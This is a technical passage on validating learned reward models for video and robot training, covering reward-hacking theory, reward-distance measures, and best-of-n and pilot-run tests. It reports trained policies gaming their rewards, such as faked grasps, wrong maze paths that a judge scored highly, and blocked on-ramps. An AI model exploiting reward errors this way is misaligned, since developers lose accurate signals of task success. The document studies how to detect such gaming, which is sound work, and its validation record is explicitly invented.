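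In the example, quality rises from 0.50 to a peak of about 0.71 near β = 0.21. It then falls to 0.52 at β = 0.1 and to 0.08 at β = 0.05.

The covariance equals the correlation multiplied by the standard deviations of score and quality, so the spread of the scores matters too. A reward that gives nearly the same score to every rollout changes the policy slowly, even if it ranks them perfectly. Group-relative training removes most of this effect by dividing by the standard deviation of the scores.

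### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Theorists call the learned reward a proxy and the target the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the pair hackable if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. If there are no such policies, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward gives one point for each room, but the proxy leaves out the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable. It sometimes gives the same score to two policies that differ in true reward, but it never ranks them in the opposite order.

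The result changes if the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans the attic with probability 0.9, and otherwise cleans nothing, earns 0.9 under both rewards. A policy that cleans only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite order.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when every randomised policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The proof describes a policy by its visit counts, meaning how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. A policy's expected return is the sum of each visit count times the reward for that action in that state, so the return rises steadily in one direction through the space of visit counts. If the proxy and true returns rise in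 different directions, some small change in the visit counts raises one and lowers the other. A policy that can vary its action probabilities freely can make that change.

Restricting training to good policies doesn't avoid the problem. The theorem also applies to the set of all policies close to the proxy's optimum and to the set of all nearly deterministic policies, because both sets contain policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

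A finite set of policies is different, because the small step may lead to a policy outside the set. A useful unhackable proxy then nearly always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original statement of this result by requiring that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. This excludes sets of only two policies, because if the true reward prefers one of them, an unhackable proxy that distinguishes them must rank them exactly as the true reward does. The paper also proves a similar impossibility result for policies that exploit errors in a world model, but finds no corresponding exception for finite sets.

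These theorems rule out a guarantee against hacking but don't predict that hacking will occur. They assume a finite number of states and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. The definition is also strict, since it counts a proxy as hackable even if its only disagreement is undervaluing some excellent behaviour that training would never have found. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend training a policy on a learned reward in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

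### Low error without low regret

Making the learned reward's average error very small may not prevent these problems. Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Fluri and others for the result that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret, which is the true reward lost by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one.

The 1% example shows how this can happen. The reward is wrong by 1.2 on one rollout in a hundred, so its average error is 0.012. But the policy with the highest possible score always uses the exploit, so its quality is 0 when it could have been 1. If exploits occurred once in 10,000 rollouts, the average error would fall to 0.00012, but that policy's regret would be the same.

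Agreement before training can guarantee a limit on regret if the test covers every behaviour that training could produce. Regret here is the true value lost by choosing the behaviour with the highest learned reward instead of the best one. If each behaviour makes up at least a share p of the test rollouts and the average error is ε, no single behaviour can have an error above ε/p. Regret can be at most twice that, because the learned reward may be too low for the best behaviour and too high for the chosen one. If the rarest behaviour makes up one rollout in 10,000, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.000005, which a test set of a few hundred rollouts could not establish.

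### Correlated proxies and the choice of penalty

A correlation can support a guarantee if the trained policy also stays close to the initial one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward on the initial policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy makes the true reward lower than it was under the initial policy. They then prove that

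gain in true reward / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [gain in score / σ_score − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The two σs are standard deviations under the initial policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy has moved from the initial one. It is the average ratio of a behaviour's new frequency to its old frequency, minus 1, where the average is taken over the new policy's behaviour.

The proof splits the score into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder. After both rewards are rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the remainder has a variance of 1 − r² under the initial policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much a quantity's average can change when the distribution shifts, so the remainder can contribute at most √((1 − r²) × χ²) to the gain in score, and the rest must come from the true reward.

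The next table applies the formula to the 1% example. Gains are in standard deviations.

| Rollouts drawn | Gain in score | χ² | Guaranteed change in quality | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.33 | at least +0.38 | +0.54 |
| 16 | 1.60 | 7.3 | at least +0.57 | +1.05 |
| 100 | 2.08 | 46 | at least −0.67 | −0.45 |

The guarantee is cautious, but it correctly certifies the first two choices and withholds approval from the third.

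In practice, r is hard to estimate because it must be the true correlation, including the effect of rare exploits. A tester whose 100 rollouts happened to contain no exploits would estimate r as 1. The term that limits optimisation would then be zero, and the formula would wrongly imply that every gain in score is a gain in quality. The theorem also doesn't cover behaviour that the initial policy never produces. Even when it applies, it may not guarantee any improvement although a better policy exists, as Laidlaw and colleagues show with a constructed case.

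The theorem leads to a penalty of λ√χ², where λ = σ_score √(1 − r²). Training subtracts this from the average score instead of the usual multiple of the KL distance. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

The χ² penalty is much stricter than a KL penalty on behaviour that was rare before training. Suppose exploits make up half of all rollouts after training. If they made up 1% before, the KL distance is 1.6 and χ² is 24. If they made up 0.01%, the KL distance is 3.9 and χ² is about 2,500. The KL distance is little more than twice as large in the second case, while the square root of χ², which the penalty uses, is ten times as large.

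Penalties also differ in what they compare. KL penalties usually compare the actions that two policies choose in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare the policies' occupancy measures, which describe the situations each policy reaches and the actions it takes in them. In their simulation of insulin treatment, a policy gives slightly less insulin than the initial one at each step. The actions look almost the same, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a language model that gives a single response. A robot policy takes many steps, so small differences in its actions can build up as they do in the insulin example.

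They tested both ideas in five settings. The table shows the true reward, where higher is better.

| Setting | Initial policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin treatment (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
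| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

In all five cases, the proxy correlated with the true reward on the initial policy's behaviour, yet optimising it without a penalty lowered the true reward. In the traffic simulation, for example, the proxy is average speed. Human drivers who go faster usually have shorter journeys, but the trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway sped up while other drivers waited indefinitely.

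These results are good evidence that a positive correlation before training is not enough to ensure a good result. They are weaker evidence about how often training fails despite one, because most of the settings were already known examples of reward hacking. The comparison of penalties also favours all the penalised policies, since the researchers used the true reward to pick the best penalty strength for each method. A developer would need true outcomes to do the same. On the language model, the advantage of χ², 0.13, is smaller than the variation between training runs with the KL penalty.

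### Rare, extreme errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask when a KL penalty fails completely. They treat the score as true quality plus an error, and show that whether the penalty fails completely depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise.

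The proof considers a policy that produces errors above t with a probability of 1/t and otherwise behaves like the initial policy. This raises the average score by roughly 1 or more, however large t is. The KL distance depends on how rare such errors were at the start:

| t | KL distance if the initial probability is 1/t² | KL distance if the initial probability is e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.94 |
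| 10,000 | 0.0008 | 1.00 |

In the heavy-tailed column, the policy needs less and less KL distance for the same gain in score. It can therefore reach any average score with almost no KL distance, while true quality stays about where it began. In the light-tailed column, the KL distance needed doesn't shrink to zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit.

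Many video rewards can't have a heavy upper tail because their scores lie between 0 and 1, and neither can Wang and colleagues' formula, whose maximum is zero. But an upper limit on the score rules out only the extreme case in which the KL penalty is almost zero. The 1% example never gives a score above 1.2 and still fails, because its errors occur only where quality is zero and so aren't independent of quality. Errors are likely to depend on quality in this way whenever a policy earns its score by doing something other than the task.

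Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models for language. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 ordinary model responses scores that looked approximately normal, and so light-tailed. The researchers then searched for text with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best result 1% of the time would have a KL distance of 13.35 but raise the average score by less than 0.03. This suggests that the KL penalty worked against that attack, but it isn't evidence about reward models for robot video. The researchers consider independent errors unlikely in practice.

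### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Another approach compares the reward functions themselves instead of correlating scores with labels. Two functions can give different numbers and still favour the same policies. For example, one might reward a robot only when the cup reaches the plate, while another also adds reward for each centimetre the cup moves closer and subtracts the same amount for each centimetre it moves away. These extra terms largely cancel over a rollout, leaving an amount that depends only on where the cup started and ended. Potential shaping, a general form of this change, never alters which policies are best. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount on later reward.

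*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which ignores such changes. The calculation has three steps.

1. Put each reward R into a standard form by adding E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)] to the reward for taking action a in state s and reaching s′. The capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. Any potential shaping cancels.
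2. Calculate the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution.
3. Convert it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1.

If the distance is D, the regret from optimising one reward instead of the other is at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward. K is large enough that neither reward's best policy makes any transition more than K times as often as the coverage distribution does. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the coverage distribution covers the transitions the trained policy will make.

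The guarantee is also loose. Suppose every reward is 1 or −1 and γ is 0.99. Returns lie between −100 and 100, so regret can't exceed 200. Even with perfect coverage (K = 1), the formula gives a bound below 200 only if ρ is above about 0.97. With K = 10, ρ must be above 0.9997.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simple maze, where a simulated point mass moves around a wall to a goal. They trained policies on five rewards and measured each policy's return under the true reward. A policy trained on the true reward itself scored −5.2. The table's correlations are calculated from the published distances.

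| Reward | ρ, random actions | ρ, mixture of random and expert | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on reward labels | 0.997 | 0.999 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.991 | 0.994 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.35 | 0.67 | −27.3 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | −0.20 | −0.60 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.999 | 0.68 | −30.4 |

The researchers designed Mirage to defeat the test. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one point on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random actions rarely reach that point, so on random rollouts Mirage appears closer to the true reward than either of the two rewards that worked. The expert never needs to go there either. Combining random and expert behaviour revealed the difference, because the expert sometimes got the agent around the wall and random actions then took the agent away from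 the goal.

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) define a later family of distances with a tighter guarantee than EPIC's. They remove potential shaping and any difference that disappears given the environment's possible transitions, then rescale the rewards and measure the distance between them. A small STARC distance is both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, measured as a share of the range of returns that policies can achieve. EPIC's guarantee isn't relative to that range, so a policy can lose a large share of the achievable return even when the EPIC distance is small.

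In 49,152 comparisons between random rewards in small artificial environments with 32 states and four actions, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. The distance was much harder to estimate in a simulated arm with continuous movement. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and an equivalent, shaped version, when it should have been zero. Their estimates still put the rewards they compared in the right order.

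These distances are hard to use for video rewards for several reasons:

- They need a true reward for individual transitions. A tester usually has only a label for the whole rollout.
- EPIC's first step combines states drawn independently, which for video could mean a cup on the table in one frame and on the plate in the next. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) explains that this takes learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate.
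- Many video rewards score a whole clip and can't be reduced to a sum of rewards for single transitions.
- The number of possible frames is enormous. Sampling covers few of the transitions, a difficulty that *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses for reward distances in general.

If a reward gives one score per rollout, a tester can instead correlate scores with outcomes across whole rollouts. Gleave and colleagues used a version of this as a baseline and found it more sensitive than EPIC to the choice of rollouts. Their advice on coverage still applies. Adding rollouts from a few other policies, such as an older checkpoint or one with extra random movement, can reveal errors that the initial policy's rollouts would miss. The tester should report results from the added rollouts separately, because they change the mix of rollouts that the initial policy produces.

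### Agreement across rollouts and across trained policies

Medicine has a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, which are measurements used in place of the outcome patients care about. A surrogate can predict the outcome across individuals without predicting a treatment's effect on that outcome.

The standard example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die, and some drugs suppressed the extra beats. Encainide or flecainide had already suppressed them in the trial's 1,498 patients, who then received either one of these drugs or a placebo. The results, published in 1991, showed 63 deaths among the 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among the 743 on placebo. Extra beats did predict death, but the drugs increased deaths even though they improved this surrogate.

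Researchers validating a surrogate therefore also compare treatments across trials, to see whether larger effects on the surrogate go with larger effects on the outcome. For a learned reward, an individual corresponds to a rollout and a treatment to a training run. An AUC on the initial policy's rollouts measures the association between score and success across individual rollouts. Measuring the association across training runs requires several trained policies, with the change in score and the change in success for each.

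Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment is a small example. They trained the first initial policy on five rewards and measured how much Robometer's average score changed under each.

| Reward used for training | Change in Robometer's score | Change in success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +0.137 | +10.2 |
| Re-rendered Robometer | +0.127 | +14.1 |
| Robometer's recipe | +0.075 | +5.7 |
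| Ground truth | +0.062 | +13.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +0.057 | +5.9 |

Robometer's score and the success rate both rose in every case. Although Robometer had an AUC of 0.850 on the initial rollouts, the size of the rise in its score did not show how much success rose. Training on the ground truth and on RoboReward-8B raised Robometer's score by almost the same amount, but success rose more than twice as much with the ground truth. The correlation across the five rows is 0.41, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.95 because there are so few points.

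More evaluation rollouts wouldn't narrow that interval much, because each reward contributes only one point. A convincing study would need many rewards, each with repeated training runs. This is expensive to do with robots, and most of the comparisons so far come from language models. Luo and colleagues cite 2025 papers by Kim and others and by Wen and others for the finding that accuracy in ranking a fixed set of answers only imperfectly predicts behaviour after optimisation.

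### What agreement before training is good for

Offline agreement is more useful for rejecting a reward than for approving one. If score and quality have a negative covariance among rollouts from the same starting image, the derivative formula predicts that even gentle optimisation will lower quality. If the covariance is near zero, there is no reason to expect an improvement. A high positive covariance removes these grounds for rejecting the reward, but is not enough to approve it.

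The maze results fit this pattern. Both rewards that agreed poorly with the true reward produced bad policies. Of the three that agreed well on random rollouts, two produced good policies and the third, Mirage, did not.

A tester can also be wrong to reject a reward. The two adversarial rewards came from a method that trains a policy and a reward together, and the policies trained alongside them did well, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. The rewards failed only when Gleave and colleagues used them to train new policies from scratch. Noisy labels or harmless offsets between tasks can also cause a low correlation, so the tester should rule these out before rejecting a reward.

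Rejecting a reward early saves a training run, and the same labelled rollouts can be used to test any number of candidate rewards.

Offline agreement can also justify mild selection. If a tester labels 300 independent rollouts from the initial policy and finds no failures with a top score, the tester can be 95% confident that such failures make up less than about 1% of that policy's rollouts. At that rate, best-of-4 would rarely select one. Best-of-100 could still select them often, and the test puts no limit on how often they occur if the policy continues to train on the score.

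## Trying the reward under limited optimisation and deciding how to use it

The labels collected so far are for rollouts from the initial policy. The next tests use the reward to change the mix of rollouts gradually, first by best-of-n selection and then by a short training run.

### Best-of-n as a test

Suppose the initial policy succeeds in 32% of its cup rollouts. Its failures include near-static videos and false grasps, in which the cup rises in the video without a firm grip and the real gripper knocks it over. Sorted by score, the rollouts look like this:

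| Scores | Average score | Success | False grasp | Near-static | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 0.95 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Next 15% | 0.85 | 65% | 25% | 2% | 8% |
| Next 30% | 0.65 | 50% | 15% | 1% | 34% |
| Bottom 50% | 0.30 | 10% | 4% | 0% | 86% |

The highest of n scores falls in the top 5% with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, in the next band with probability 0.95ⁿ − 0.80ⁿ, and so on. If the outcomes within a band are unrelated to the score, these probabilities give the result of selection (percentages are rounded):

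| n | KL distance | Average score | Success | False grasp | Near-static | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.52 | 32% | 13% | 1% | 54% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 43% | 18% | 2% | 37% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 52% | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.85 | 54% | 32% | 5% | 10% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 | 51% | 39% | 6% | 4% |

Success levels off by n = 8 and then dips, while false grasps increase at every step and nearly double by n = 4. A plot of the score alone would show only steady improvement, so the tester should also plot success and each failure type against n.

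The second column measures how far selection moves the policy:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

A rollout that scores above a share u of the initial rollouts becomes n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely to be used. The formula is the average of the logarithm of this factor over the chosen rollouts. It is exact if no two rollouts tie, and an upper bound otherwise. Ties can be common. *RewardVerse* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a general vision-language model, asked to write its scores as numbers, gave both videos the same score in 182 of 240 pairs. Selection among tied rollouts is random, so the test applies less pressure than n suggests when there are ties.

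The tester can reuse the same N labelled rollouts from one starting image for every n, ranking them from the lowest score (k = 1) to the highest (k = N). The rollout at rank k has the highest score in a fraction C(k − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n) of all groups of n, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 16 rollouts and n = 4, the top rollout is selected in 25% of the groups, the second in 20% and the third in 16%. Averaging the labels with these weights for each n, and then averaging over images, gives the whole curve.

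The pool of rollouts for each image should be larger than the largest n. If each image has only 16 rollouts, selection at n = 16 keeps just the one with the highest reward, so 100 images yield only 100 rollouts. The success rate would then have a standard error of five percentage points, and the dip from 54% to 51% could be chance. The rise in false grasps from 13% to 39% is too large to be explained that way.

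### Proxy and gold rewards

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the best-known curves of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models. Human labels for every level of optimisation would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold reward, in place of people. They trained other reward models, the proxies, on preference labels from the gold model, and then optimised a language model against each proxy.

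The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d = √KL and the gold score measured from its starting point, these curves fitted well:

- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

α sets how fast the gold score improves at first, and β sets how soon it starts to decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would be at d = 2, a KL distance of 4. Best-of-n reaches that distance at n of about 150, so a test that stopped at n = 16 would show only improvement.

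Larger proxies and proxies trained on more data generally allowed a higher gold score. In this experiment, a KL penalty acted much like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given KL distance. The gold reward was itself a model, and the proxies learned from its labels, so the experiment doesn't capture how a model's judgment differs from a person's or a robot's.

Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, so the same KL distance doesn't mean the same optimisation pressure under both methods. In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment, the trained policies ended at a KL distance of about 185 per rollout from the initial policy, a hundred times that of best-of-16. Best-of-n also chooses only among rollouts that the initial policy can already produce. A good best-of-n result therefore supports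 using the reward for selection at the values of n tested, but a training run is needed to show that the reward is suitable for training.

### A short training run

The pilot should resemble the planned run in everything except length.

1. Use the planned optimiser, group size, KL penalty and amount of random exploration, and repeat the run with at least three random seeds.
2. Save copies of the policy along the way, for example after 0, 10, 20 and 40 updates.
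3. Generate rollouts from each copy, using the same starting images each time and none from training.
4. Label visual quality, execution outcome and failure type afresh, without telling raters which copy made each rollout.
5. Score everything with the training reward and with an evaluator that did not supply it.

Detecting a small change in a failure's rate takes many labels. If the rate rises from 13% to 18%, the tester needs about 800 independent rollouts from each of two copies for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. For a rise from 13% to 25%, about 160 from each are enough.

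A lack of improvement doesn't always mean the reward is bad. *Wan-R1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a reward calculated from the correct path to train a video generator to solve mazes. Training went poorly when it started from a base model that almost never produced an exact solution, but it worked once the model had first learned from demonstrations.

The clearest warning sign is a score that rises while the reference stalls or falls. Liu and colleagues saw something close to this when they used a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, to judge whether each video solved the maze. The generator learned to move the agent along plausible but wrong paths, and Qwen2.5-VL scored those videos highly. Liu and colleagues attribute the high scores to visual cues of purposeful motion, such as smooth movement and an agent that stays clearly visible.

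The reward that replaced it tracks the agent and sums three terms: 0.3 for an exact solution, 0.5 times the share of steps completed before the first error, and 0.2 times a measure of how unchanged the maze stays. The last term is meant to stop a generator from earning credit by removing walls.

Even this reward needed checking for a second sign, which is a specific failure that grows while success also rises. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, exact solutions rose from 4.2% to 30.6%, but the maze fidelity score fell from 94.1% to 73.0%. Part of that fall may be harmless because solving the puzzle moves the boxes, but only someone watching the videos could tell how much. The rate of exact solutions, which was the target, also fell from 56.9% to 47.9% on irregular mazes, while it rose on the other four types.

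### Loss of motion and diversity

Quality scores can hide a loss of motion. Weng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation*, trained a video generator to produce a Japanese anime style. They compared maximising the learned reward directly with maximising a bounded version of it:

B(R) = −η × log(1 + exp((T − R)/η))

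T is a target score, set at the 75th percentile of the scores of real anime, and η is half the interquartile range of those scores. Well below T, an extra point of R adds nearly a full point to B. At T it adds 0.5 points, and at 2η above T it adds 0.12, so the incentive to raise the score further shrinks.

| Measure | Before training | Direct reward | Bounded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anime style, average percentile on a separate classifier | 59.3 | 69.5 | 68.7 |
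| Videos with substantial motion | 21.2% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Subject consistency | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.977 |
| VideoScore2, average of three scores | 3.88 | 3.91 | 4.00 |

With the bounded reward, the style score was less than a point lower and motion fell less, though still by nearly a third. Subject consistency and VideoScore2, a learned video evaluator, both rose while motion fell, so a tester who relied on either would have missed the loss of motion.

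In a second experiment, Weng and colleagues trained a smaller generator with a modified form of group-relative training. The share of videos with substantial motion rose from 12% to 28% while the style score rose by ten points. Anime often moves less than live action, so the style could still explain some of the motion lost in the first experiment, but this result makes that explanation weaker.

The modification matters when using a bounded reward because ordinary group-relative training divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, which restores the differences that the bound shrank. Weng and colleagues instead divide by a constant fixed during each stage of training, so updates become weaker as the scores approach the target.

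They never used their style classifier to supply the reward, but they did use it to choose which saved copy to report. The style gains are therefore less independent than they look, although the prompts used for that choice differed from those in the final evaluation.

Diversity should be measured separately, because a generator can produce eight good videos that are nearly identical. One option is to turn each video into a vector of image features and average 1 − cosine similarity over all pairs of videos generated from the same starting image. A practical alternative is to check whether the reference success rate still improves when the trained policy gets more attempts. Liu and colleagues' model kept improving up to 16 attempts, with smaller gains after eight.

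### Watching what the reward does not measure

Tang and colleagues ran a small trial based on this idea. Their reward model, RewardVerse, reads the prompt and writes five weighted criteria without seeing the video. It then scores the video on each criterion and takes the weighted average. They trained the generator Wan-2.2-A14B on the visual quality score alone, did the same with an earlier reward, VideoReward, and measured other properties with the benchmark VBench.

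| Measure | Before training | VideoReward | RewardVerse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging quality, closest to the training target | 0.640 | 0.648 | 0.653 |
| Average of six quality measures | 0.808 | 0.804 | 0.809 |
| Average of three measures of fit to the text | 0.428 | 0.392 | 0.446 |
| Human action | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.950 |
| Subject consistency | 0.898 | 0.881 | 0.894 |

Both rewards worked when judged by the target alone. They differed on the measures that neither run was optimising, where VideoReward made the videos fit their prompts less well.

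Offline agreement with human judgements gave no clear warning. On a benchmark of human preferences about visual quality, VideoReward chose the preferred video in 75.6% of pairs, excluding ties, compared with 66.0% for RewardVerse. But that benchmark comes from VideoReward's own training data. On separate ratings of visual quality, RewardVerse did better, with a correlation of 0.66 compared with 0.46 for VideoReward.

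The trial has one run per reward and no uncertainty intervals, so small differences such as 0.648 against 0.653 mean little. The clips were only 17 frames long, and none of the separately listed properties measures the amount of motion.

### Wider exploration puts more demand on the reward

A pilot that explores less than the planned run puts less pressure on the reward than it seems to. *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that exploration and verification must grow together. A generated video has no direct test of correctness, and more varied rollouts give the policy more chances to produce one that looks convincing without completing the task. If wider exploration made an exploit ten times as common, from 0.1% to 1% of rollouts, the share of eight-rollout groups with at least one exploit would rise from 0.8% to 7.7%.

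Robot world models trained on two general-purpose rewards, VideoReward and UnifiedReward-Flex, produced some bad videos that scored highly. Four patterns recurred: blur or an obstruction hid the defect, the robot barely moved, the background became simpler, or the motion broke physical laws. One video with an obstructed view scored 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality.

Their alternative has a vision-language model describe the video before it sees the instruction, compare that description with a fixed list of requirements, and return to particular frames when the evidence is unclear. The result combines task completion T, physical plausibility P and visual quality V:

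R = (0.70T + 0.20P + 0.10V)(0.5 + 0.5P)

Without a gate, a clean video of a complete failure (T = 0, P = 1, V = 1) would score 0.30, more than the 0.25 for a partly completed task with major physical and visual defects (T = 0.45, P = 0.25, V = 0.3). The gate sets the score to zero if the evidence shows failure or isn't enough to judge. On 60 clips of failed or unobservable attempts, the system gave 48 a positive score without the gate and none with it. The full system also gave a positive score to all 20 clips that showed real progress.

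This evidence is weaker than the counts suggest. The reference labels were automatic, and the researchers had used the same clips to develop the system. Counting every positive score as an error also penalises any reward that rarely outputs exactly zero. The two general-purpose rewards failed on all 60 clips by this count, but they may still have ranked failures below successes. The gate also has a drawback in training. When all eight rollouts in a group fail, they get equal scores, so the policy learns nothing from them.

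For exploration, Li, Lin and colleagues added more noise to the moving parts of the video than to the background. With their reward, this method scored 85.6 on a measure based on questions about the videos' content, compared with 84.0 for an existing sampling method. Applying the same noise pattern in the wrong places scored 83.3. These results support exploring where things move, but they all used the same reward, so they don't test whether a weaker reward would have failed under the same exploration.

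### Matching the evidence to the use

A reward that isn't safe to train on may still be useful for something else.

| Use | What the scores must get right | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering recorded data | The order of whole rollouts, on a scale that means the same for every task | Pooled AUC and the error rate at the chosen threshold |
| Choosing among candidates | The order of whole rollouts from one starting image, especially at the top | Best-of-n results by failure type |
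| Monitoring a robot as it works | Failures at the moment they happen | Share of failures caught, delay, and false alarms per attempt |
| Dense reward for training | The order of rollouts and of moments within them, including behaviour that training will produce | All of the above, with contrast cases and repeated pilot runs |

A reward needs to be much more reliable if a developer filters repeatedly, each time training on the videos that were kept and generating new ones. Suppose 1% of videos exploit the reward, each round keeps the top-scoring quarter, and the exploits are always kept. If the retrained generator reproduces the filtered mix, exploits make up 4% of its videos after one round, 16% after two and 64% after three.

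If the selector compares two videos at a time, the tester should show it each pair in both orders. Tang and colleagues found that one vision-language model changed its verdict on 79% of 48 pairs when the order was swapped. It still did so on 56% when given written criteria to follow.

A correct final score comes too late for monitoring, since the robot may already have dropped the cup. False alarms also add up. A monitor that checks once a second and wrongly reports a failure on 1% of checks would interrupt 26% of otherwise successful 30-second attempts, assuming its errors are independent.

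A dense reward, which gives credit throughout a rollout, needs the most evidence because training can exploit an error in it at any step, repeatedly. If a reward gives 0.25 when the cup is lifted and subtracts nothing when it is dropped, an arm that lifts and drops the cup four times gets as much reward as one that completes a task with a reward of 1. Liu and colleagues' maze reward avoids this by counting correct steps only up to the first error. They still preferred a dense reward because rewarding only exact solutions gave most early attempts zero, which left little to learn from.

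### When a flawed reward still helps

Applied strictly, these requirements would reject some useful rewards. EVA's reward, for example, has no term for the task, but optimising on it with early stopping still raised execution success.

In a similar case, Weng and colleagues trained each reward on real images and then tested it on held-out pairs of generated images. The images in a pair had the same random seed and the same prompt, except that one prompt also asked for the target attribute.

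| Attribute | Pairs | Image with the attribute requested scores higher | AUC over all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faded vintage look | 2,000 | 92.7% | 0.82 |
| Oil painting | 2,000 | 94.0% | 0.84 |
| Muscular build | 2,000 | 74.6% | 0.69 |
| Anime (video) | 250 | 92.0% | 0.87 |

These pairs were also used to help choose the version of each reward model, so the figures are probably a little high. The reward for muscular build was clearly the weakest. A separate classifier picked the right image in 97% of such pairs, so the images weren't the cause.

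Training on that weak reward still raised the average percentile for muscular build from 52 to 63, and HPSv3, a general measure of image quality, rose slightly from 9.47 to 9.55. The better reward for oil paintings produced a larger gain, from 51 to 76, but HPSv3 fell from 10.8 to 10.1. That fall may partly reflect the style, since painted images lack photographic detail. Either way, the validation figures didn't predict which run would do worse on general quality.

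Early stopping needs a limit on each type of serious failure as well as a measure of success, because failures such as false grasps can increase long before success falls.

### A validation record

The record below is for the invented reward in the best-of-n example, extended to four tasks. Before seeing any results, the developers set two conditions for each use. Success had to rise by at least five points, and the 95% interval for false grasps had to stay below 25%. They limited false grasps because these often knock something over, and a person then has to reset the table.

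| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Among videos from the same starting image, those with higher scores succeed more often when a simulator executes their commands |
| Reward | Fine-tuned vision-language model, version 1.2, with a fixed prompt, eight frames and scores from 0 to 1 |
| Sample | 1,600 rollouts from the initial policy: four tasks, 25 starting images per task, 16 rollouts per image, none used to train the reward |
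| Labels | Simulator outcome for all; two blinded raters for visual quality on 300 (kappa 0.71); 60 repeated on the robot, with the same outcome in 52 |
| AUC by task | Cup onto plate 0.81, cup onto shelf 0.78, spoon into mug 0.75, lid onto pot 0.69; average 0.76 |
| AUC of successes against each failure type | Other failures 0.85 (870 rollouts), false grasps 0.43 (204), near-static 0.24 (18) |
| Mean scores | All rollouts 0.52, false grasps 0.71, near-static 0.84; the check by failure type flags both |
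| Contrast cases, 20 pairs each | Correct order for object beside the target 18, wrong object 17, flickering success above clean failure 16, frozen first frame 11 |
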